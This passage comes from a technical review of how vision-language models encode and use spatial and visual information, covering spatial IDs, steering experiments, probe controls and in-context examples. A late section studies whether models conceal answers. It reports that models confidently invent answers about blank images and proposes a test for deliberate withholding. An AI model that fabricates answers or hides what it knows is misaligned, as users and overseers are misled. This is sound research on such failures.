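With photographs, the model must also connect each position with the object named in the question. In the question "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", the word "dog" comes after the image, so its token can attend to the patches that show the dog. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, propose that the model uses this attention to add a vector for the dog's position, which they call a spatial ID, to the state of the word.

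To isolate these vectors, they pasted pictures of objects into each cell of a 4-by-4 grid on natural backgrounds and asked questions such as "Is there a dog?" If φ(o, i, j) is the state of the word for object o when the object is in cell (i, j), and φ̄(o) is its average over all 16 cells, the spatial ID for that cell is

Δ(i, j) = average over objects of [φ(o, i, j) − φ̄(o)]

Subtracting φ̄(o) removes what the state contains about dogs in general, and averaging over objects leaves what their states share when the objects are in the same cell. In the middle layers, the 16 resulting vectors roughly form a grid when projected onto a horizontal and a vertical direction.

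A simplified calculation shows how this could arise. Suppose the vector of a patch at position p is its content plus a positional code, s + Pψ(p), where ψ(p) encodes the position and P is a fixed matrix. An attention head that looks only at the object's patch adds W_out·W_V·(s + Pψ(p)) to the word's state. Subtracting the average over positions cancels the content s and leaves

Δ(p) ≈ W_out·W_V·P · (ψ(p) − ψ̄)

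where ψ̄ is the average positional code. The spatial ID is then a linear copy of the patch's position. The calculation assumes that the word attends to the right patch. If "dog" attends to the cat, the same mechanism copies the wrong position.

To find where position has an effect, Kang and colleagues ran a model on a photograph and its mirror image with the same question. At one layer, they replaced some states from the original run with those from the mirrored run and computed

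shift = (P_original − P_swapped) / (P_original − P_mirrored)

where each P is the probability of the answer that is right for the original photograph. A shift of 0 means that the swap had no effect, and 1 means that it had the full effect of mirroring the picture. Swapping the image positions had a strong effect in early layers, which faded with depth, while swapping all the text positions had a growing effect in later layers. Swapping only the object words mattered in a narrow band in between. Position thus seems to pass from the image to the object words and then to other text tokens.

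As a control, the team changed the picture's colours instead of mirroring it, and got shifts of up to 20 in either direction. These values are not very informative, because changing the colours hardly affects an answer about left and right, which leaves the denominator close to zero.

In a more direct test, the team replaced an object's spatial ID with one from the opposite side. Across 11 models, this reversed the preference between the right answer and its opposite in a median of about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The rate for random vectors is high because the change was so large. By the paper's definition, each added vector is five times as long as the state, although the team also claims that the change roughly preserves the state's length. The difference between the two rates is still strong evidence that the vector's direction matters. Models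 that answered more spatial questions correctly were also easier to steer with spatial IDs.

### When the word carries the wrong position

Spatial IDs can also help explain individual errors. Kang and colleagues projected the states of both object words onto the horizontal direction and checked whether their order matched the photograph. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, wrong answers tended to go with wrong spatial IDs. In those cases, the later layers received a wrong position and used it.

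This failure differs from the one in *Sophon*, and it begins earlier than the utilization failures in which a model doesn't use a correct signal at the end. It could start in the encoder or when information moves from the image patches to the word. To find out which, the team blurred either the object or other parts of the photograph. Blurring other parts mattered relatively more for LLaVA's wrong answers than for its right ones, so they suspect that its encoder fails to detect the object. Llama showed no such difference, so they suspect that its failure occurs in the transfer from patches to words.

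The blur test cannot really distinguish between an encoder that fails to record the dog's position and a model that attends to the wrong patch. If the word "dog" attends to the wrong patch, the answer will depend on other parts of the picture even if the encoder has recorded the dog perfectly. Kang and colleagues call their diagnosis preliminary. A probe on the patches that show the dog, run only on the model's errors, would be a better test of whether the encoder had the right position.

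Steering also showed that LLaVA-1.5 confuses height with depth. Moving an object's spatial ID up or down changed the model's preference between "above" and "below", as expected, but also its preference between "front" and "behind". The model may be using height in the picture as a cue for distance. That cue often works for objects standing on the ground, but it fails for a lamp hanging close to the camera. In such cases, the model could encode the two-dimensional position correctly and use it in its answer, but still get the depth wrong.

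### Moving an object to another quadrant

Wang and Xu examined when spatial directions affect the answer. They asked ten models from five families which quadrant of a photograph contained a named object, with options A to D. They steered the state at the object's word towards another quadrant, as described in the first section, with a strength of 5. They computed the quadrant averages from photographs other than the one tested. They measured the effect as the percentage of trials in which the target letter scored highest of the four, minus the percentage when they instead added a random vector of the same length.

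Two controls suggest the effect is specific to the object's position. Adding a direction for the wrong axis changed the result by at most 3.1 points, and adding the correct direction at a word for something other than the object changed it by at most 1.7 points.

The table gives the largest effect at any layer, in percentage points, for each of three prompts. The first asks for only the letter, the second adds "Let's think step by step", and the third asks the model to describe where it sees the object and then answer with only the letter. The last column gives the accuracy of answers generated with the letter-only prompt, before and after steering towards wrong quadrants.

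| Model | Letter only | Step by step | Describe location | Generated accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.6 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 74.2 → 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 8.9 | 0.3 | 11.7 | 77.5 → 61.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 16.8 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 55.8 → 36.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 16.8 | 4.2 | 15.3 | 69.2 → 60.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 77.5 → 56.9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 9.7 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 81.7 → 65.6 |
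| Gemma-3-4B | 17.8 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 40.0 → 26.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 50.8 → 32.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 55.8 → 46.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 32.5 | 0.0 | 40.3 | 50.0 → 50.0 |

With the letter-only prompt, steering worked in all ten models, so the position encoded at the object's word can influence the answer. But Wang and Xu added the difference between the averages five times, which is much larger than a normal change of position. When they added it only once, the effect was at most 5.3 points, so a realistic change at that word rarely decides the answer. Other tokens still contain the object's original position, which probably limits the effect of changing one word.

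Steering changed answers in these photographs only from about the middle of the network onward, although early layers supposedly carry the direction. Wang and Xu did not measure how well the early layers of their own models separate the quadrants, so the evidence for early encoding comes from Kang and colleagues. In Kang and colleagues' study, swapping the object words mattered only in the middle layers. In the earliest layers, the word may not yet carry the position. If so, the difference between the quadrant averages there would be mostly noise, and a failure to steer would not show that the model had encoded a position that it did not use.

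The depth also depends on the data. With photographs from GQA, another collection, the effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B was already 8.3 points at layer 4 of 28 and peaked at 13.7 points at layer 8. LLaVA-OneVision had a similar profile. To establish a delay between encoding and use, researchers would need to run a probe and the intervention at each layer on the same photographs.

Information about the object's position then moves from the object's word to later text. In InternVL3-8B, adding a direction to the object's word had its largest effect on the GQA photographs at layer 12 (11.2 points), while adding the same direction to the final prompt token had its largest effect at layer 20 (45.5 points). Most of the models showed this pattern, which fits the movement from object words to later text that Kang and colleagues observed. In Janus, however, adding the direction to the final token tended to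 make the target letter less likely.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

With the step-by-step prompt, the effect was close to zero in eight of the ten models. Wang and Xu conclude that text reasoning stops the object's word from influencing the immediate answer, while a prompt about the visible location preserves that influence.

The way they measured the answer offers a simpler explanation. They compared the logits of the letters A to D as the first word after the prompt. A model told to think step by step normally begins with a sentence, so the ranking of the four letters there may have little to do with its eventual answer. For example, "A" may lead because it is also a common first word in English sentences. If one letter always leads by a wide margin, steering can raise the target's logit without putting it first. In InternVL3-8B, steering raised the target's logit by 0.421 under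 the step-by-step prompt but never changed the leading letter. The step-by-step prompt also removed the effect on colour questions in all ten models, so the result is not specific to spatial reasoning.

The prompt to describe the location also differs from the step-by-step prompt by ending with a request for only the letter. Wang and Xu tried another prompt that told the model to note the object's position and answer with only the letter, without writing a description. This prompt and the description prompt had almost the same effects across the ten models, with a correlation above 0.99. The request for a letter, rather than any visual reasoning, could therefore have restored the effect. A prompt that combined "think step by step" with "answer with only the letter" would help to separate the two explanations.

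Wang and Xu partly address the timing problem with a control in three models. They let each model write its reasoning without intervention, then changed the object's word in the prompt just before the model gave its letter, keeping the written reasoning. The target's logit rose in all three models, by 0.309 to 0.538 at layer 16. The leading letter changed clearly only in LLaVA-OneVision, where the effect was 12.5 points, compared with 16.8 for the letter-only prompt. The effect was 1.1 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and −0.5 in InternVL3-8B.

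In LLaVA-OneVision, most of the influence remained when the model reached its answer. In the other two models, the written reasoning may already have determined the answer. If the reasoning says the object is at the top left, the model can take the answer from that sentence, so a change to the object's word may have less effect. The model would then be storing the position in a different place and would not necessarily have lost it.

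The effect was more widespread when the models reasoned with the intervention already in place. Under the step-by-step prompt, steering lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3-14B and Gemma-3-12B by 13 to 16 points. Any large disturbance could cause part of this drop, but the models also chose the target quadrant 6 to 12 points more often than with a random vector. The position encoded at the object's word can therefore influence the reasoning and, through it, the answer.

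For some other models, these generated answers are of little use as evidence. With the step-by-step prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right 9.2% of the time and InternVL2.5 4.2%, while guessing would give 25%. The models probably often failed to reach an answer within the 128-token limit. In a related test with the same limit, more than a third of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's outputs contained no readable answer.

Wang and Xu also looked for an attention head that blocks the position during step-by-step reasoning. Switching off one head in layer 27 of InternVL3-8B raised the steering effect by 6.3 points. But the effect in this experiment was 9.5 points with the head switched on, whereas it was exactly zero in the main experiment for the same model, layer and prompt. Until that difference is explained, the result is weak evidence that the head blocks the position.

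### The exception of Janus

Janus-Pro-7B shows the largest steering effect in the table, but its generated answers did not become less accurate. With the prompt to describe the location, the target letter ranked first 40.3 percentage points more often under steering than with a random vector. When Janus generated a full answer to the same prompt, its accuracy rose from 57.5% to 60.3%, even though the intervention pushed it towards wrong quadrants. Wang and Xu suggest that Janus produces its text through a route that the spatial direction does not affect.

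The difference may be at least partly due to the generation test steering Janus too late in the network. The test used layer 16, but steering with the letter-only prompt had its largest effect at layer 12. In the GQA photographs, the effect of steering Janus fell from 31.5 points at layer 12 to 0.2 at layer 16. Repeating the generation test at layer 12 would show whether steering Janus really changes the letter scores but not the written answer.

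Wang and Xu also report that the location prompt has nearly six times the effect of the letter-only prompt in Janus. They compare the two at the layer where the location prompt works best. If each prompt is measured at its own best layer, as in the table, the ratio is about 1.2.

### Why the whole answer can be missing when its parts are present

To report a spatial relation between two objects, a model has to compare their positions. For example, to decide whether the dog is left of the cat, it has to subtract one horizontal position from the other and connect the sign of the result with a word. If the hidden state at the word "dog" contains only the dog's position and the one at "cat" contains only the cat's, neither contains the difference. Because of the causal mask, the model can compute the difference only at the later of the two words or at a token after it. A linear probe that receives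 both hidden states can do the subtraction itself, so its success would show that both positions are available, but not that the model has compared them.

Rotation in *Sophon* requires many such comparisons, each with a multiplication. The two-step paths that Yoshida and colleagues tested have a similar structure, since the model must follow one arrow to a node and then find the arrow that leaves it. Results on both tasks were near chance, even though simpler properties of the same pictures were easy to decode.

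Small errors also add up when an answer has several parts, so a model can often get the whole answer wrong even when it usually gets each part right. If it reports each of eight properties correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all eight right only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* reports that, compared with controls trained on shuffled labels, its probes recovered overall quantities but rarely a complete description of an object. The low scores for complete descriptions are weak evidence that the encoder lacks the parts of that description, because the probes have the limits discussed with the encoder view.

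### Which spatial errors are failures of use

The strongest evidence that models fail to use encoded information comes from tasks where the model must identify the direction of a shift or a change of size between two clouds of dots. Linear probes on the encoders are almost perfect on these tasks, and training the language model corrects most of the errors without changing the encoder. The models seem to fail to compare the two clouds, so they may never have represented an answer such as "left" in a form that later layers could have reported.

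For a named object in a photograph, the encoded position causally affects the answer in every model tested. If the object's word encodes the right position but the answer is wrong, the later layers have failed to use it. If the word encodes the wrong position, as in many of the errors of LLaVA-1.5 and Llama-3.2-Vision, the cause lies in the encoder or in the transfer from patches to words. Only an encoder error would be a representation failure, and existing experiments do not establish how often that occurs.

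The probe results don't settle why the model fails on rotations. The encoder may lose detail, but the probes would also fail if the encoder kept every dot and no part of the model matched each blue dot to its red copy. Gazak and colleagues could test this by giving the language model the correct matches, for instance by drawing a thin line between the two dots in each pair. If accuracy then rose well above chance, matching would be the step the model was missing. If accuracy stayed at chance, the model would also lack a way to work out the direction of rotation from matched pairs.

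## Whether a successful probe shows that the model had the answer

Researchers train a probe on the right answers to the same question they ask the model, which has usually had no such training. A readout gap could therefore reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model had worked out. As an extreme case, a neural network trained on raw pixels can learn to count objects in photographs. That network is a nonlinear probe on the VLM's input, but its success would only show that photographs contain evidence of how many objects are in them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a state preserves all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

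Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure how much a probe can do by itself. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so if "dog" drew the adverb tag, it was tagged as an adverb in both training and testing. ELMo cannot have encoded these arbitrary tags, so a probe can only predict them by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

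| Probe and states | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large nonlinear probe memorised random tags almost as well as it predicted real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The last row shows a different control, in which a network with random weights supported 96.3% accuracy. Most of the score therefore did not depend on what ELMo had learned about context. The same check would be useful for VLMs. The probes that found black stones in single patches, for example, might do nearly as well on an untrained encoder.

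The table also complicates comparisons between layers. Probes on layer 1 have slightly higher accuracy than probes on layer 2 but lower selectivity, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that they rely more on the identity of the word. In a VLM, a probe's accuracy could likewise fall from one layer to the next because individual pictures have become harder to recognise, even if the answer is equally well encoded in both.

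### Random labels for pictures

A control task for pictures needs something that appears in both the training and test data, as words do in text. In the drawings by Alghisi and colleagues, each arrangement of shapes appears in 24 versions. Researchers could assign each arrangement a random number and train the same classifier to predict it. If the classifier could predict the numbers for versions it had not seen in training, memorising the arrangements could also explain its near-perfect counts.

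Many studies instead shuffle the labels among individual examples and test the probe on new examples. *CARD* (2026) probes VLMs for what a character in a scene believes. Its probes were right 91.6% to 100% of the time with true labels and 47.4% to 52.0% with shuffled ones. This drop doesn't rule out a spurious cue, although *CARD* argues that a probe relying on one would also score highly with shuffled labels. If a clause in the caption gives away the true label, shuffling breaks the link between the clause and the label, so the probe falls to chance whether it relied on the belief or the clause.

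Shuffling the labels cannot show whether a probe learned the task during its own training, because no probe can predict random labels for new examples. It can detect faults in the scoring, such as an advantage from picking the best of many layers on the test data. *CARD* also ran a more informative control, which removed the influence of the clause and the camera view. The best probes' accuracy changed by at most two points, and the clause alone gave near-chance accuracy.

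*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike the real task because their ideal solution is pure memorisation. The word "love" always has the same tag in the control task, but in real language it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on the control task's random tags comes from the probe alone. Its own method scored 74.48% on them, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

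High selectivity also doesn't show that the model computed the answer. The formula that added up the black stones would be highly selective, since it would predict real counts perfectly and random numbers badly.

### Clues that accompany the answer

A probe can be right for reasons largely unrelated to the property it is meant to detect. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) notes that the size of objects, their density and the area they span influence people's judgments of number. A probe for counts could use the same cues, and a probe for errors could use clutter, as El-Shangiti and colleagues warn.

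One remedy is to shuffle labels only among examples that share the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for text models. Its probes predict whether copying a state from a chain of written reasoning will let the model answer correctly. Copies from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The paper therefore built controls by shuffling the success labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any others. The real probes' AUC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same control would suit the error detectors for counting, with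 labels shuffled among pictures that have the same number of objects.

Veikherman and colleagues trained probes on every colour but one and tested them on the held-out colour, and did the same for materials and shapes. A probe that never trained on yellow examples cannot succeed on yellow by having learned which objects are usually yellow. But it could still succeed through a cue that works for every colour, such as a general tendency of the model to associate objects with their usual colours.

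A useless probe can have high accuracy when one class is much more common than the other. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a VLM would answer correctly. In one setting, InternVL3 was right only 14% of the time, so always predicting an error would have been 86% accurate. The probe's accuracy was 73.5%, but its AUC was 0.470, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

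### The best of many layers

Reporting a probe's score only from its best layer inflates its accuracy, just as reporting the best position did for Yoshida and colleagues' diagrams. If the true accuracy were 80% at each of 36 layers and the layers' errors were independent, the highest score on 200 pictures would average about 86%. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers tend to fail on the same pictures. Nested selection avoids this by choosing the layer on one part of the data and measuring accuracy on another, as in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026).

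The size of this inflation varies in other kinds of models. For text models, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that it added between 0.1 and 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. For models of brain recordings, *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that it added 0.034 to scores on average and 0.191 at most. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer appeared better than the last layer but was worse once the layer was chosen without using the test data. Inflation of this size cannot explain a readout gap of 60 points, but it could make an answer seem to peak in the middle of a network and then fade.

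The problem is worse when researchers count an error as "encoded" if the right answer appears at any of several layers. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Genpei Zhang, 2026) used such a rule on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. It applied the logit lens, which has no training and so cannot have learned the task. The right answer ranked first in at least one middle layer for 74.5% of LLaVA-1.5's errors, 91.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and 68.5% of InternVL3's.

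But these figures may reflect a preference for "yes" in the middle layers. Zhang reports that the right answer appeared in 95% to 100% of cases where a model wrongly answered "no", and in less than 5% of cases where it wrongly answered "yes". Middle layers that favoured "yes" for every picture would produce the same pattern. This explanation fits LLaVA best, because Zhang's counts for Qwen show that the right answer also appeared in 24 of the 42 errors where the model did not answer "no".

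Adding a middle layer's word scores to LLaVA's final scores corrected 122 of the 142 wrong "no" answers that had a hit, but none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers. A constant bias towards "yes" would do the same, and would also turn correct "no" answers into wrong ones. Zhang does not claim that overall accuracy improved.

Zhang also tested whether the middle-layer states affect the answer. The test replaced the states for one picture with states from a second picture, which had the opposite right answer and which the model had answered correctly. Almost none of the answers changed, and Zhang concludes that the encoded signal is not causally active. However, if the model wrongly answered "no" to the first picture, then the right answer to the second was "no", and the model gave that answer too. Copying states between two runs that both end in "no" is unlikely to change the answer to "yes" even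 if the signal matters, so the null result is almost no evidence that it doesn't.

### A short list of possible answers

A probe chooses among the few labels in its training data, while a model that answers freely chooses among all the words in its vocabulary. This difference alone can make the probe more accurate than the model. LLaVA's accuracy on ImageNet, for example, doubled when researchers ranked the category names for it. The particular words on the list can also affect accuracy.

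In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) created simple scenes of two objects and asked models where one was relative to the other. They looked for cases in which a model was always right with two options, such as "left" and "right", but lost at least 80 points of accuracy when they added a third, such as "behind". They found 55 such cases across seven models. Adding the spatial word lowered accuracy by an average of 97.8 points, compared with 16.7 for an irrelevant word such as "violin".

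When the models made these errors, linear probes on the final prompt token still identified the true relation 99.8% of the time. With a blank picture and the same prompt, accuracy fell to 13.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the wording of the question cannot explain the probes' success. But the probes were already more than 92% accurate at the first layer, probably because the scenes are so simple that a linear rule can find the relation before the model has done much processing of the picture.

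The models' correct answers with two options seem to be better evidence, because the models produced them without a probe. But each case includes only pictures with the same true relation. A model that always preferred "left" to "right" would get every picture correct when the answer is "left". Ruling this out would require the same model, given the same two options, to also answer correctly when the answer is "right".

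### An estimate that allows for the probe's mistakes

Veikherman and colleagues, whose results appeared briefly in the first section, tried to estimate how often a VLM errs despite having the evidence, while allowing for an imperfect probe. Let φ be 1 if the model's visual representations contain enough evidence for the right answer and 0 if they do not. The quantity they want is the share of errors that are utilization failures:

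μ = P(φ = 1 | error)

Nobody can observe φ, so a probe's verdict M serves as a proxy for it. M is 1 if the probe detects evidence for the true answer. For the question "What is the color of the traffic light?", M is 1 only if the probe detects both the traffic light and its colour.

The colour probe is the logistic regression described in the first section, which takes one rank score per layer. The object probe uses a similar score that compares "traffic light" with the rest of the vocabulary, and a second regression trained to distinguish the inside of the box from the outside. A version that measured attention from the object's name to the box did better at this task. The best combination reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

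This design answers several of the sceptical objections. The attribute probe receives only about 30 numbers, so it has much less room to learn the task than a classifier that receives a whole state, yet it detected attributes at least as well in both models. The numbers also come from the model's own output matrix. The researchers gave the VLMs the list of possible answers (11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes), so the models did not have to choose from an open vocabulary. However, the researchers supplied the bounding box for the probe, while the models had to find the object themselves.

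To allow for the probe's mistakes, the team edited the pictures on which the models had erred. They hid the evidence by adding noise to the object, or highlighted it by blurring everything else, and ran the probe again. With all rates measured on the original errors, the bounds are

1 − P(M = 0) / P(M = 0 after hiding) ≤ μ ≤ P(M = 1) / P(M = 1 after highlighting)

Suppose the probe detects evidence in 80% of errors and finds none in the other 20%. It finds none in 60% after hiding, and detects evidence in 95% after highlighting. The lower bound is then 1 − 0.20/0.60 ≈ 67%, and the upper bound is 0.80/0.95 ≈ 84%.

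For the lower bound, errors without evidence make up a share 1 − μ of the total. If the probe finds nothing in at least 60% of them, they contribute at least 0.6(1 − μ) to the 20% of errors in which it finds nothing, so 1 − μ can be at most one third. For the upper bound, if the probe detects evidence in at least 95% of the errors that contain it, 0.95μ cannot exceed 0.80.

### What the bounds assume

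Both bounds depend on an assumption that the team calls probe dominance. The probe must find nothing at least as often when evidence is truly absent as when it has been hidden, and it must detect evidence at least as often when it is truly present as when it has been highlighted.

The first half fails if the original pictures contain misleading cues that the noise removes. Suppose a model recognises a table but does not encode what it is made of. The word "wood" may still rank highly because tables are often wooden, and the probe will then falsely detect evidence for the right answer. Noise hides the table as well as its surface, so the edited pictures make false detections look rarer than they are. The lower bound in the invented example assumes that false detections occur in at most 40% of errors without evidence. If the true rate were 60%, and the probe detected 95% of the evidence present,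 μ would be only 57%.

The second half fails if highlighting makes the evidence clearer than in the original pictures. If the probe detected only 85% of the evidence in the originals and made false detections 10% of the time, μ would be 93%, above the supposed upper bound.

The team's estimates for colour, material and shape, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, are the values of P(M = 1). The lower bounds, 77.5% and 61.0%, assume false-detection rates of at most about 31% and 23%, respectively. For any other false-detection rate f, the smallest possible share is

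(P(M = 1) − f) / (1 − f)

| Assumed false-detection rate | LLaVA, smallest share (%) | Qwen, smallest share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.7 | 66.7 |
| 30% | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| 50% | 68.8 | 40.0 |
| 70% | 48.0 | 0.0 |

The claim that most errors are utilization failures therefore holds for LLaVA unless the probe falsely detects evidence in more than about 69% of the errors that lack it. For Qwen, the limit is 40%, so the misleading cues described above could more easily undermine the claim.

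The lower bound also depends on the strength of the noise. With no noise it would be zero. The strongest noise tested on LLaVA cut detection from 86.5% to 10.4%, which would give a lower bound of about 85%. The team chose a moderate level that visibly damaged the object but left the right answer recognisable. Highlighting raised detection only to 88.8%, so the upper bound is close to 100%.

The labels may also make some reasonable answers look like utilization failures. To simplify the dataset's annotations, the team counted octagonal, diamond-shaped and spiky objects as "triangular", rectangular ones as "square" and beige ones as "white". The probe could learn these conventions from its training examples, but nobody taught them to the VLMs. Running the probe on the model's wrong answer as well would help identify such cases. If it detected evidence for "round" as often as for "triangular",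 the picture or the label would be ambiguous.

### Directing attention to the object

The team also tested whether the probe's result predicts which errors are easy to correct. At every layer, they increased the attention from each question token to the object's patches, multiplying its weight by about 7.4 before rescaling the total to 1. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected evidence and 12% of those in which it had not. It also made 4.74% of the previously correct answers wrong.

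The result supports the diagnosis because the intervention adds no information about the right colour, although it does use the annotated box to direct the model's attention to the object. Part of the difference could arise because large, clear objects are easier for the probe to detect and may also be easier for the model to identify once it attends to them. Comparing errors on objects of similar size and clarity would separate these explanations. About three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so a lack of attention to the object explains only some of them.

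Veikherman and colleagues note that their method does not yet apply to counting or spatial relations, so the 84.4% does not measure how often errors on the three-legged ostrich or the rotated dots involve a failure to use information the model has encoded.

### What "knows but does not say" can mean

When a probe succeeds on inputs that the model gets wrong, this supports the claim that evidence for the answer was available. In everyday speech, though, someone who knows an answer can usually give it when asked in another way. Some VLM errors come close to this. For example, one model completed captions with the wrong word although it had correctly answered direct questions about the same picture. But a model that fails to count 75 separately encoded stones may never have computed the number 75. Steering a model towards the true label doesn't show that it had the answer either, because the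 researchers supply the label.

Encoded visual evidence may also be about as strong when a model answers wrongly as when it answers correctly. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* reports that, across 3,451 pairs of models and pictures, the strength of the visual encoding predicted which answers were right with an AUC of only 0.528, where 0.5 is chance. The presence of evidence therefore cannot explain why a model failed on a particular picture.

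"Knows but does not say" can also suggest that the model is hiding something. Hong and Quan (2026) use similarly suggestive terms, "visual sycophancy" and "split beliefs", in *To See or To Please*. They asked nine open models questions about pictures and then repeated the questions with a black image. In 28.1% of 9,000 cases, the black image made statements such as "The image is completely black" more probable and clearly changed the model's word probabilities, yet the model still invented an answer. Human judges found that 80% of these answers contained no sign that the image was blank.

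Hong and Quan say that "sycophancy" does not mean the model seeks the user's approval, and their test puts no pressure on it to please anyone. Their probes distinguished black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in every model, but they conclude only that the models' internal states register the missing picture. The probes do not show that the models use this signal. An earlier version of the paper labelled many explicit refusals as sycophancy because it compared the probability of the model's response with that of a fixed refusal sentence. A model nearly always assigns its own response a higher probability, even when that response is a refusal. In the corrected results, the models refused or said that the image was blank in 47.8% of cases.

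A model conceals an answer only if it can give the answer and withholds it because of what would follow from giving it. The readout gap provides no evidence that models withhold answers for that reason. Models miscount dots and confuse left with right even when nothing in the prompt gives them a reason to hide the answer, and their mistakes tend to follow familiar counts, preferred answer letters and particular words in the options. Many of the errors also disappear after training on a few thousand examples of the task, as expected if the model lacked a skill.

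Researchers could test for concealment by keeping the picture and the question the same and changing only the stated consequences of a correct answer. If the model answered correctly when nothing was at stake and wrongly when the truth would count against it, while a probe found the same evidence both times, concealment would become a serious possibility. Without this comparison, a monitoring system that treated a wrong answer as deception whenever a probe could find the right one would flag most of LLaVA's mistakes about the colour of ordinary objects.

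## Whether training, prompting or larger models remove the gap

Each of the four explanations predicts that different changes will correct the errors.

| Cause of the error | Should help | Should not help |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder misses the answer | A better encoder or sharper pictures | Prompts, or more attention to the right patches |
| The answer is in an unreadable form | Training the projector or the layers after it | Prompts |
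| The language model leaves readable information unused | Training the language model, or more attention to the right patches | A better encoder |
| Learned expectations override the evidence | Warnings, worked examples, or hiding what makes the subject recognisable | The same changes on pictures with no familiar answer |

These predictions are rough because training one component can compensate for a fault in another, as the fine-tuning experiments showed. A better encoder might also strengthen the visual evidence enough to outweigh an expectation.

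### Worked examples in the prompt

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the override view by putting solved examples before the question. Each example is a different picture with the same question and the correct answer for that picture. The examples contain no information about the test picture, so they can help only if the model already receives the visual information it needs.

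The five tasks are counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. The test has 650 ordinary pictures and 510 edited ones, such as a three-legged peacock. The examples cover the possible answers about equally and mix ordinary with edited pictures, so a model cannot gain by repeating the most common answer.

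With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on edited pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32B version's accuracy rose by 15.1 points on edited pictures and fell by 1.6 points on ordinary ones. The override view predicts this difference, because an expectation causes errors only when it conflicts with the picture.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from five models of about 30B parameters, with ordinary and edited pictures combined. The fourth column gives the overall gain, recalculated from the team's separate results for the five tasks.

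| Model | All tasks, 0 → 16 examples | Reported gain | Recalculated gain | Counting legs, 0 → 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49.1 → 64.7 | 15.5 | 2.3 | 30.0 → 31.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.9 → 79.6 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 33.0 → 53.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.1 → 74.5 | 30.3 | 19.6 | 30.0 → 46.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 52.4 → 70.6 | 18.3 | 3.2 | 30.0 → 30.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 75.2 → 86.6 | 11.5 | 11.1 | 42.0 → 76.4 |

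The average gains reported for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 are inconsistent with the results for individual tasks, because they exceed the models' largest gains on any single task (4.4 and 6.2 points, respectively). The evidence that examples help is therefore good for three of the five models and weak for these two, which hardly improved at counting legs.

Some of the remaining gain is unrelated to expectations. On plain drawings of arrow-like objects, which have no usual direction, Qwen3.5-27B named the direction correctly 15.0% of the time without examples and 99.9% with 16 examples. Guessing among the six options would give about 17%. The examples probably clarified the question or the answer format, since the model could clearly detect the arrows. The scoring counts any answer without curly brackets as wrong.

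With the examples, Qwen3-VL-32B used the legs in the picture rather than only learning to expect unusual animals. Its accuracy at counting legs rose from 4.2% to 35.8% on edited pictures and fell from about 68% to 61% on ordinary ones. Suppose a model recognised each animal without counting its legs, and gave the usual number 61% of the time. The other 39% of its answers would be spread over four unusual numbers, so it would be right on only about 10% of the edited pictures, well below the actual 35.8%.

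Examples of counting simple shapes raised the model's overall accuracy at counting legs from 32.1% to 43.5%, about half the gain from examples with animals. Examples with blank pictures lowered it to 28.4%. Reminding the model of the task therefore helps, even without a hint that the animals may be unusual.

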